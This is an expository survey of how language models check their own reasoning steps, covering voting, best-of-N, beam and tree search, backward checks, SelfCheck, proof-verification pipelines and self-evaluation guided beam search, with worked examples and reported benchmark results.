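# How language models check their own reasoning steps: self-verification and discriminator-guided reasoning

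## Reasoning in steps, and why the steps are checked

Self-verification and discriminator-guided reasoning are methods for catching mistakes in the steps a language model writes on the way to an answer. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. On hard questions, it usually does better if it first writes out its working, called a chain of thought. One wrong step can make the answer wrong, so researchers have developed many ways to score the steps and act on the scores. The scorer is called a discriminator, or verifier. In self-verification, the model that wrote the steps also scores them.

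### How a model writes a chain of thought

The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models reason in steps. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only the answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Developers now train "thinking models" to write long chains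 of thought before they answer.

Much of the research on checking uses two sets of mathematics problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems at five levels of difficulty.

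Both tests have since become easy for frontier models. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. *RIMO* (2025), which introduced a harder olympiad test, reports that by 2025 the best models exceeded 90% on MATH and 95% on GSM8K. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test set saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and too close together to tell apart. Of the 60 test sets they studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Older results on GSM8K and MATH still show how a checking method works, but a ten-point gain for a weak model is weak evidence of how much the method would help a model with only five points left to gain.

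Models answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning steps before the answer. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps and, in another test, write the steps after the answer. In both tests, accuracy was about the same as with no steps at all. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, and it solved 20.6% of problems with the steps and 5.2% without them.

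Sampling, however, does not test whether a step is true. The model favours tokens that are probable after the text so far, and a fluent mistake can be very probable. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many solutions from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and computed the probability the model gave to each, adjusted for length. Right and wrong solutions had such close probabilities that the model in effect rated them "similarly likely". Counting the final answers with each weighted by this probability gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, about the same as the 74.4% from a plain count. This result comes from one 2022 model and covers only whole solutions, so it leaves open whether a model does better when asked directly about its work.

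### How errors add up

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it is about 36%. In general, the chance that *n* independent steps are all correct is *pⁿ*, where *p* is the chance that each one is correct.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the step at which a chain's chance of success drops below one half. This is ln(0.5) / ln(*p*), rounded up, which gives step 14 at 95% accuracy per step and step 69 at 99%. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore allow much longer chains, which is why checking steps can help. A checker that caught four errors in five, never raised a false alarm and always led to a correct replacement would cut the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, and ten-step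 solutions would be right 90% of the time instead of 60%.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the calculation: every step has the same chance of failing, failures are independent, and the final answer is right if and only if every step is. Multiplying probabilities doesn't require the first two. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) shows that the chance that a whole chain succeeds is always the product of the chances that each step is right given that the earlier ones were. Equal accuracy and independence only make it possible to use the same probability for every step.

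In practice, a model's errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then had them keep a running total as new words arrived, one per turn. Most models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, models were less accurate at turn 100 the more wrong totals there were, though Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show this effect. The strict formula already counts a chain as failed at its first error, so the effect matters mainly for whether a model can recover.

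Some writers apply the same formula to tokens and get a more pessimistic result. With a 1% error rate per token, only 37% of 100-token texts would be free of error. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that only 5% to 10% of tokens carry decisions that depend on distant context, and that the rest have little risk of error. They argue that reliability therefore depends on the number of decisions rather than the length of the text. Their argument combines findings from other studies, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one test set, but it is still a good reason to count steps rather than tokens.

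The assumption that every step must be right is the weakest, because later steps sometimes repair earlier ones. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues could write that models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on problems from MATH, using GPT-4o to mark failures in their reasoning. When the reasoning had at least one failure, thinking models reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, against 17.8% for ordinary models. Not all of these right answers came from repairs, since lucky guesses also counted as failures. On a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often than the thinking models. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that models have particular trouble recovering from a wrong first step on harder problems, and it calls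 their capacity for self-correction overstated.

### Choosing among solutions

Because sampling involves chance, the same model can produce many different solutions to one problem, and some may be right and others wrong. The methods below differ in how they choose among these solutions. The apples problem, with invented numbers, is the example for all of them.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it produces the same solution on every run. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.5 after "23 − 20 =" and gives "43" a probability of 0.3, greedy decoding writes 3 every time. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would write 43 every time, and repeating the run would never expose the mistake.

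Self-consistency, or majority voting, samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Suppose three of ten solutions reach the correct answer, 9, and the other seven are spread over 27, 49, 18 and 3, with at most two on each. The vote returns 9, although the model is wrong 70% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of voting to this scattering of wrong answers. If most solutions make the same mistake, more samples make the vote more likely to return the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a vote over 40 solutions. The method needs final answers that a program can compare and count, so it doesn't work for essays or proofs.

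With best-of-N, the system samples N complete solutions, has a discriminator score each one and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose four solutions end in 27, 27, 49 and 9, with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. Best-of-N returns 9, whereas a vote would return 27 because it is the most common answer. Best-of-N can select a correct answer that appears in only one sample, as Cobbe and colleagues hoped to do in 2021 when they trained a verifier to rank 100 solutions per problem. It can just as easily select a wrong answer that appears only once but scores well.

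Beam search applies the scores before the solutions are complete. It extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps only the best few after each step. Suppose it keeps two, and the candidates for the first step are 23 − 20 = 3, with a score of 0.7, 23 + 6 = 29, with 0.6, and 23 + 20 = 43, with 0.1. The search drops the last candidate and extends the other two. Their best continuations, 3 + 6 = 9 and 29 − 20 = 9, give the same answer. If the discriminator had given low scores to both correct first steps, beam search would have discarded them permanently.

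Tree search keeps the unused branches in memory so it can return to them. If the discriminator at first gives 23 + 20 = 43 the highest score, the search follows that branch and reaches 43 + 6 = 49. When 49 gets a score of 0.1, the search goes back to 23 − 20 = 3 and continues from there. Backtracking requires extra calls to both models, and a poor discriminator can send the search down one bad branch after another.

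These methods share a structure, which Chen, White and colleagues (2024) divide into three parts in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* A generator proposes steps or solutions, a discriminator scores them, and a rule uses the scores to decide whether to keep the best, drop the worst, go back to an earlier step, or send the solution to the generator for revision. In majority voting, the number of votes replaces the discriminator's score. Dividing the system this way lets researchers change one part and hold the others fixed. Chen, White and colleagues found that tree search needs an accurate discriminator to be worth using. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) lists the model itself, an external program such as a code interpreter, and a separate model as possible discriminators.

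### Right answers and right reasoning

A model can reach a right answer by wrong steps. A solution to the apples problem that runs 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 × 3 = 9, gives the right number, but nothing in the problem justifies the multiplication. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, therefore report two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The trace error rate is the share of problems with a right final answer whose working contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human annotators. They separate the two because anyone with an answer key can filter out wrong answers, but this doesn't catch wrong reasoning behind a right answer, which is more harmful to a student trying to learn the method.

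Estimates of how often models reach right answers through faulty reasoning vary a good deal. Wei and colleagues read 50 right answers from one model and found faulty reasoning behind two. Uesato and colleagues give a trace error rate of 14.0% for the best earlier system with a known figure. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about a supplied text, measures how often faulty reasoning still leads to a right answer. Of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% reached the right answer, some because the model corrected itself and others because it relied on memorized facts that happened to fit.

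A wrong step does not always mean a wrong argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies 24 solutions that reached the right answer but had an error in their reasoning. In eight, the error was in a line of thought that the model was only exploring or later repaired. In seven, it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. A discriminator that rejects every solution containing a false statement would reject all 24, so we have to define "correct" before we can judge how well a discriminator works.

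### Measuring a discriminator

Once there is a definition, the measurement is a matter of counting. Take 100 solutions, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong, and a discriminator that accepts or rejects each one:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong solutions | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the discriminator accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects, 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, 54 of 64, or about 84%.

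One figure alone can be misleading. A discriminator that accepted everything would have a perfect true positive rate and be right about 60 of these 100 solutions, but it would catch no errors. Precision also depends on how hard the problems are. If only 100 solutions in 1,000 were correct, a discriminator with the same two rates would accept 90 correct solutions and 225 wrong ones, and its precision would fall to 29%. An acceptance is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where the generator fails most often.

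False alarms accumulate over a chain of steps, just as errors do. If a discriminator accepts each correct step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, it will accept every step of a correct ten-step solution only 35% of the time.

Researchers hold four views on where a good enough discriminator should come from. Some expect the generator to judge its own work, either by answering when prompted or through the scores it assigns as it writes. Others train a separate discriminator. A third group trains the generator to check its work as it reasons. The strictest researchers trust only a sound checker, a program such as a proof checker that never accepts a wrong solution to the problem as formally stated. These groups disagree about whether models can find their own mistakes, whether judging steps works better than judging whole solutions, and whether guided search is worth the extra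 computation.

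## The view that a model can verify its own answers when asked

On this view, a language model can already check its own work and only needs the right prompt. Supporters point out that checking an answer is a different task from finding one. Solving an equation takes algebra, but anyone who can do arithmetic can substitute a proposed solution and see whether the two sides are equal. A model could therefore fail on most attempts and still recognise a correct answer when it produces one. If so, self-verification needs no labelled examples or second model, and it should improve whenever the model gets better at generating answers.

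Asking whether a solution is correct did not work with early models. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the right solutions to GSM8K problems and 98% of the wrong ones. On MATH it accepted every solution. They suggest that the question requires the model to do several things at once (understand a step, find what it relies on and judge it), that checking is rare in training text, and that a model rereading its own mistake is likely to repeat it. A better question might still work, and researchers have tried several.

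### Working backwards from the answer

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) turns the check into a new problem for the model to solve. In the paper's example, Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the model is asked how many more Jackie has. The right answer is 2, but a model that adds instead of subtracting gets 18.

The method first samples several solutions, five in the main experiments, and collects their answers. The model rewrites each answer as a statement, for example that Jackie has 2 more apples than Adam. A program then replaces one number in the original problem with X, adds the statement and asks the model for X. In the new problem for the candidate answer 2, Jackie has X apples, Adam has 8, and Jackie has 2 more than Adam. The model calculates X = 8 + 2 = 10, which matches the hidden number. For the candidate answer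 18, it gets X = 8 + 18 = 26, which does not match.

The program hides each number in turn, has the model solve each new problem ten times and counts the matches. In the paper's illustration, 18 gets one match, from an attempt that happened to arrive at 10, and 2 gets four, so the method returns 2. This is best-of-N with the backward check as the discriminator. The score of a candidate *y* is

score(*y*) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1[*a*ₚᵣ = *f*ᵣ],

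where *f*ᵣ is the *r*-th number in the problem, *a*ₚᵣ is the model's answer on attempt *p* when *f*ᵣ is hidden and *y* is added, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Weng and colleagues call this condition mask verification. Many questions have no numbers to hide, so they also offer true-false item verification, which keeps every condition, adds the candidate and asks whether the whole is correct. The score is then the number of attempts that end in "True". (The printed formula seems to have the labels of the two variants exchanged; the description here follows the paper's prose.)

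Masking generally worked better than true-false questions on arithmetic, and one of the paper's examples suggests why. Tim is making four ordinary gallons of lemonade and one that is twice as tart. An ordinary gallon takes one cup of lemon juice, and each cup takes six lemons, so he needs 36 lemons. Given the true-false question, the model solved the problem again, miscounted the lemons for the tart gallon and rejected the right answer. With the cups per gallon hidden, it wrote 24X + 12X = 36 and recovered X = 1. Masking required a different calculation, so the model could not simply repeat the original one, mistakes included, as it could with the true-false question.

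Some numbers are useless for the check. If a problem gives Dana's hours for Friday, Saturday and Sunday but asks only about weekend pay, nobody can recover the Friday hours from the answer. In the paper's example, hiding the Friday hours produced no matches in ten attempts, while hiding the Saturday hours produced eight. Hiding each number in turn avoids guessing which ones matter.

Weng and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of questions with two OpenAI models, code-davinci-001 and the stronger code-davinci-002. On GSM8K, the percentages of problems solved were:

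| | Without backward check | With backward check |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-001, one chain of thought | 13.84 | 13.92 |
| code-davinci-001, self-consistency | 23.40 | 23.59 |
| code-davinci-002, one chain of thought | 60.81 | 65.14 |
| code-davinci-002, self-consistency | 78.00 | 78.32 |

The stronger model's gain of 4.3 points is the best evidence here for the view, and it does not come from sampling alone. On 601 GSM8K problems, the candidates included the right answer and one to four wrong ones. On these problems, the backward check picked the right answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random pick and 53.4% for greedy decoding. On AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems, the check reached 74.0% and greedy decoding 56.7%.

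But majority voting alone raised the same model's accuracy on GSM8K by 17 points, and adding the backward check raised it by only another 0.3. Voting had apparently already eliminated most of the errors the check could catch. The test somewhat understates the check's value, because the check could only choose between the two most popular answers and so could not select a rarer one. Even so, the check takes a lot of computation for such a small gain. A problem with three numbers and five different candidate answers requires 150 backward solutions.

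The results for code-davinci-001 point to a second limit. Checking an answer this way requires solving a backward problem, and a model that solves 14% of the forward problems will not solve the backward ones reliably. Its gains were below one point on seven of the eight sets and eight points on the other, a multiple-choice set. The ability to check therefore seems to grow with the ability to solve, but it is unclear how much checking can add once a model solves nearly everything.

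A backward check also tests only the answer, so the hidden numbers will still match if a solution reaches the right number by an unjustified step. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) kept this design but combined the backward result with the forward vote, treating each answer's share of the votes as an estimate of its probability of being right. It combined the two because voting stops improving once there are enough samples, so any further gain has to come from elsewhere.

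### Redoing each step

SelfCheck tests the reasoning, one step at a time. Instead of asking whether a step is right, Miao and colleagues have the model do the step again without seeing the original, then compare the two. Each check takes four separate calls to the model:

1. State in one sentence what the step is trying to do.
2. List the earlier steps and facts from the question on which it directly relies.
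3. Carry out the stated aim using only those facts.
4. Decide whether the new result supports, contradicts or is not directly related to the original step.

In the paper's example, a solution has correctly reached the equation 6*x* = *x*² + *y*². The next step completes the square to get (*x* − 3/2)² + *y*² = 9/4, a circle of radius 3/2. In the first call, the model describes the step's aim as rewriting the equation in the standard form of a circle. In the second, it identifies the previous equation as the only information the step needs. Working from that equation alone, the model gets a circle with centre (3, 0) and radius 3. This contradicts the original step, which is wrong.

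The results for all the steps combine into a confidence *w* for the whole solution. If *c* steps met a contradiction and *u* steps got the verdict "not directly related", then

*w* = 2 / (1 + e^(*c* + 0.3*u*)).

A solution with no failed checks has a confidence of 1. One contradiction lowers it to 0.54 and two lower it to 0.24, while a single unrelated result lowers it only to 0.85. One contradiction does not rule out a solution, because the check itself may be wrong. Steps that pass don't raise the confidence, because otherwise a longer solution would score higher just for having more steps. Each solution's confidence is then its weight in a vote.

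With two solutions per question, Miao and colleagues' SelfCheck raised GPT-3.5's accuracy over majority voting from 71.7% to 74.3% on GSM8K and from 59.2% to 64.6% on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. These gains are less impressive than they look, because majority voting picks at random when two solutions disagree. SelfCheck could only help on questions where exactly one of the two was right. The published figures imply that it chose the right one about 61% of the time on GSM8K and 70% on MathQA, which is better than chance but far from reliable. However, in a small test on 100 MathQA questions, SelfCheck kept improving with more solutions after majority voting had levelled off.

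On the same 100 questions, the results depended on how the model was asked to check. Scores are the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing scores 50%. Asking about the whole solution scored 55.0%, and asking about one step at a time scored 57.2%. Asking about a step after first picking out the facts it relies on scored 63.1%, and the full method, which also redoes the step, scored 66.7%. Narrowing the context therefore helped more than redoing the step, though the differences are uncertain with so few questions.

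In one set of experiments, a weaker model sometimes checked GPT-4's solutions better than GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions, accuracy on GSM8K went from 87.1% to 86.9%. When GPT-3.5 checked them, accuracy rose to 88.1%, and GPT-3.5 was also slightly the better checker on MathQA. Miao and colleagues think that two different models are less likely to make the same mistake. GPT-4 was the better checker only on the harder MATH problems, where it raised accuracy from 47.9% to 51.3%.

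### Many samples and many checks

Even if a single check is unreliable, averaging many should help as long as each carries some information. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote 200 solutions per question and checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged the solution right or wrong. The solution's score was the average of these verdicts. If the top three solutions scored within 5% of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared each pair 100 times, looking for where the two solutions diverged and deciding which was right.

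The numbers of questions answered correctly, each from a single run, were:

| | One solution | Vote over 200 | Self-verification over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Exam II (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and LiveBench is a collection of regularly updated tests. On three of the four sets, the gain over voting is far larger than any that Weng and colleagues found. OpenAI's o1-preview, a thinking model, scored 7 on the same AIME exam.

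On one AIME question, checking picked out the right answer where voting could not. Of the model's 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the right answer, 601, so a vote returns 1. The checks gave the right solution a score of 0.98, while the best wrong answer scored 0.76 and the most common answer scored 0.36. This result fits supporters' prediction that a model can identify a correct answer even when it rarely produces one.

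Zhao and colleagues found that, among questions with at least one right answer in the pool of sampled solutions, accuracy rose as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that could fool the discriminator. They explain that a larger pool is also more likely to contain a right solution that is clearly argued and therefore easier to verify.

The checks worked less well on MATH, where self-verification without the pairwise comparisons got 457 questions right, three fewer than voting. The top three solutions had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores barely distinguished them. Adding the comparisons raised the total to 467, probably because a disagreement between two solutions shows the model where to look for an error. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Checking 200 solutions 50 times each, at 13,000 tokens per check, takes about 130 million tokens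 per question, or roughly $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates early cut this to $200, and using a smaller model as the checker cut it to $12.

Zhao and colleagues also tested other models on difficult cases from their experiments, this time giving them only a plain description of the task. GPT-4o recognised 31.0% of the wrong solutions as wrong and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing, while o1-preview recognised 68.8%. The researchers conclude that models have the ability to verify solutions but do not use it well without guidance, and they expect ordinary training to fix this. They have stronger evidence for the conclusion than for the prediction, though choosing cases that one model had already failed on probably made the others look worse than they would on typical solutions.

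### Checking and revising proofs

Self-verification has produced its most striking results on proofs, where it has fewer alternatives because voting does not work. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a high-school contest with six problems that each require a full proof. The system uses one model throughout, with no further training and no tools.

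The model writes a first proof, then reviews and improves it. Under a separate prompt, it acts as a strict grader and lists every fault it finds in a report. An optional call removes mistaken complaints from the report. The model then revises the proof and grades it again. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row, and stops if serious faults keep recurring.

The grading prompt instructs the model not to fix anything and to sort faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the argument, for example the claim that *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* imply *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. The grader skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks an adequate argument. The grader notes the gap, assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues. A single report can therefore list several faults,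 which gives the model more information than a bare rejection.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest, all but Problem 6, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. Huang and Yang compare this with a test by MathArena, which evaluates models on recent competitions. In that test, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its best one for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The models already judged their own work in this test, so the difference suggests that feedback and revision add much more than selection alone.

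Several things complicate that conclusion. Huang and Yang ran the pipeline as often as they needed to get a solution, so the two procedures did not use equal computation. They first solved Problems 1 and 2 with general hints, such as a suggestion to try induction, and later solved them without hints using more computation. The model also reviews its draft before any grading, which gives it a second budget of reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its first budget of 32,768 tokens on the draft, so some of the improvement may come from the extra thinking rather than from the checks. Huang and Yang report that the grader seldom missed a critical error, but they did not measure its accuracy.

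The pipeline also helped in outside tests, but by widely varying amounts. MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had released their code. The score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), experts graded another set of olympiad-style proofs. The pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.2% to 69.5% on the basic problems and from 17.6% to 24.8% on the advanced ones. Most of the advanced gain came from problems taken from past competitions. On newly written problems, the score rose only from 15.9% to 17.5%. Checking and revising can fix a nearly correct proof, but it cannot do much if the model has no workable idea.

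Later systems have nonetheless used similar designs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, which is built on Gemini Deep Think and has separate generator, verifier and reviser roles. Aletheia extended the approach from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

### Rejecting a proof for one reported flaw

Huang and Yang required a solution to pass five checks in a row because any single check might miss an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study this rule directly in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They run several checks on a proof and reject it if any check reports a flaw.

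Rejecting a proof when any one check objects catches more errors than a majority vote among the checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one check finds the error in a flawed proof 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound proof 2% of the time. With five independent checks, the chance that at least one finds the error is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance that a majority finds it is only 16%, which is worse than a single check. However, the any-objection rule also raises the chance of rejecting a sound proof from 2% to about 10%. It therefore suits a model that often misses errors but seldom objects to sound proofs. It does not help with errors that the model cannot detect on any attempt.

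The simplest version repeats the same check of the whole proof. A second version, called vertical, divides the proof into short passages and checks each one with the full proof as context. The third, called progressive, checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a flaw. With three rounds it makes at most seven checks. Finding obvious errors this way takes few checks, and the later checks cover details.

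On 300 proofs graded by experts, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs and rejected about 68% of the flawed ones, the latter figure being inferred from its combined score. Three rounds of progressive checking accepted 85.7% of the correct proofs and rejected 84.2% of the flawed ones. Twelve repeated checks of the whole proof balanced the two rates slightly better but used five times as many tokens as progressive checking.

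Some of the proofs that models seemed to reject wrongly did contain errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that experts had graded as correct but GPT-5 had rejected. They judged that nine contained a critical error the experts had missed, nine had minor faults, and only two of the objections were groundless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were groundless. Weaker models still tended to gain more from progressive checking, because they overlook more errors without it, but it also led them to reject more correct proofs. On a score that reflects both missed errors and wrongly rejected proofs, Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 0.52 to 0.79, and GPT-5-mini only from 0.78 to 0.85.

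*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a prompted system that checks research-level proofs step by step. In a set of 21 proofs, the system rejected all ten invalid ones but also three of the eleven valid ones, partly because models mistook a field's unstated conventions for errors. The sample is small. A mathematician who wants to avoid relying on a bad proof may still find three mistaken rejections acceptable.

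Better checking also led to better proofs. Huang and colleagues put their checks into a loop like Huang and Yang's and ran it with Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 IMO problems. Without checking, the model earned 13 of 42 points. Repeated checks of the whole proof raised this to 17, and progressive checks raised it to 22 with fewer tokens. Nearly all of the final gain came from two problems, and the score on Problem 5 fell from 6 to 4. The total of 22 is well below the score for the five problems Huang and Yang's loop solved, although Gemini 3 Pro is newer than the models they used. The two loops differ in their prompts and in how often they ran, so Huang and Yang's result seems to depend heavily on such details.

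### Checking in both directions

Backward and forward checks miss different errors. Suppose a problem asks for every solution of *x*² = 4 and the model answers 2. A backward check, which substitutes 2 into the equation, finds no error, but a forward check, which follows the reasoning, can reveal that −2 is missing. In a long argument, a forward check can miss a condition that a backward check would test directly.

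*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks on a finished solution. The system first tests the answer against the conditions of the problem. If the answer passes, the system lists the solution's main claims in order and checks whether each follows from the problem and the claims before it. When a check fails, the model revises the solution or, if the check itself was at fault, the plan for checking. Any change to the solution cancels the earlier passes, so the system accepts a solution only when the same version passes both checks. If it reaches its limit of rounds first, it returns the latest version. Programs for algebra and constraint solving do the exact calculations, while the model decides what to calculate and judges whether each check passes.

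Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 competition problems, using seven settings of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models. It raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. Backward checks alone reached 54.4% and forward checks alone 61.4%, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 52.2%. BiVerify corrected 40.3% of the initially wrong answers and changed 4.1% of the initially right answers to wrong ones.

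Models differed widely around this average. With thinking off, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 22.9% to 70.6%, but forward checks alone did equally well. With thinking on, it rose from 50.6% to 66.5%. The strongest setting, DeepSeek-V4 Flash with thinking on, stayed at 88.8%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving time to reason and a calculator to a model that had neither. The comparison methods had the same limit on rounds but not on calls to the model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better checking from that of more computation.

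## The view that a model's own scores can guide each step

The checks described so far run only after the model has finished a solution. Supporters of guided decoding prefer to score each step before the model writes the next one, because an early mistake can make everything after it useless. If every finished solution contains such a mistake, a later check has no correct one to select. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree of Thoughts* that about 60% of GPT-4's attempts at a number puzzle could no longer succeed after the first step.

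A search may need hundreds of scores per problem, so each one has to take little compute. Most of these methods therefore derive the score from the model's probabilities instead of having the model write a critique.

### Turning a verdict into a number

The technique comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, followed by two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They took the probability the model gave to (A) as its estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. The lettered options give each verdict a single token, so the model doesn't spread its probability over many wordings of the same reply.

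Such a score is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on answers written by people, though overconfident at the extremes. But its scores for its own answers were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples. With 20 examples, they became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average answer.

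Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs, distorted the probabilities, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them.

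### Self-evaluation guided beam search

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, used Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice question to score single steps instead of whole answers. The same model writes and scores the steps, under different prompts. In the mathematics experiments, a step is usually a line of Python code, and a computer runs the finished program to get the answer.

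The scoring prompt contains a few worked examples. In one, Allison buys CDs at $7 each, pays $4 for shipping on the whole order and spends $60 in total. A mistaken solution adds the shipping to the price of every CD, giving 7 + 4 = 11. The example marks this step "(B) Incorrect" and then explains why. Because the letter comes first, the search can get the score from one token, before the model generates an explanation.

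The score *C* of a step is the probability of "(A) Correct", given the question and all the steps so far. The search combines it with *P*, the probability that the model gave the step when writing it. The score of a partial solution with steps *s*₁ to *s*ₜ is

*E* = ∏ᵢ *P*(*s*ᵢ)^λ × *C*(*s*ᵢ)^(1−λ),

where λ sets the balance between the two. Xie and colleagues used λ = 0.5, which gives them equal weight.

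Suppose the model has two candidates for its first step, A and B. Step A has *P* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.2, so the model is fairly likely to generate it but gives it a low score for correctness. Its combined score is √(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.32. Step B has *P* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.9, for a combined score of √(0.2 × 0.9), or 0.42. Guided search therefore favours B, although ordinary decoding would favour A.

The search keeps *k* partial solutions and samples *n* continuations of each. In the main experiments, *k* was 5 and *n* was 16, giving 80 candidates at every step. The search then randomly draws *k* of these without repeats, with probabilities proportional to e^(*E*/τ). As the temperature τ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary beam search, which Xie and colleagues used when they wanted only one solution.

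To get several solutions for a vote, the researchers started with τ = 0.5 for programs and halved it after each step. If the search had to keep one of the two steps above, it would choose the better one 55% of the time at τ = 0.5 and, with the same scores, 70% of the time after two halvings. Randomness keeps the solutions varied, and lowering τ stops poor random choices from accumulating over a long chain.

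Xie and colleagues ran the method on GSM8K with Codex (code-davinci-002). The token counts for guided search include the text the model reads to score the steps.

| | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 72.0 | 300 |
| One program, guided search | 80.2 | 27,700 |
| Self-consistency | 80.4 | 7,400 |
| Guided search with a vote | 85.5 | 550,000 |

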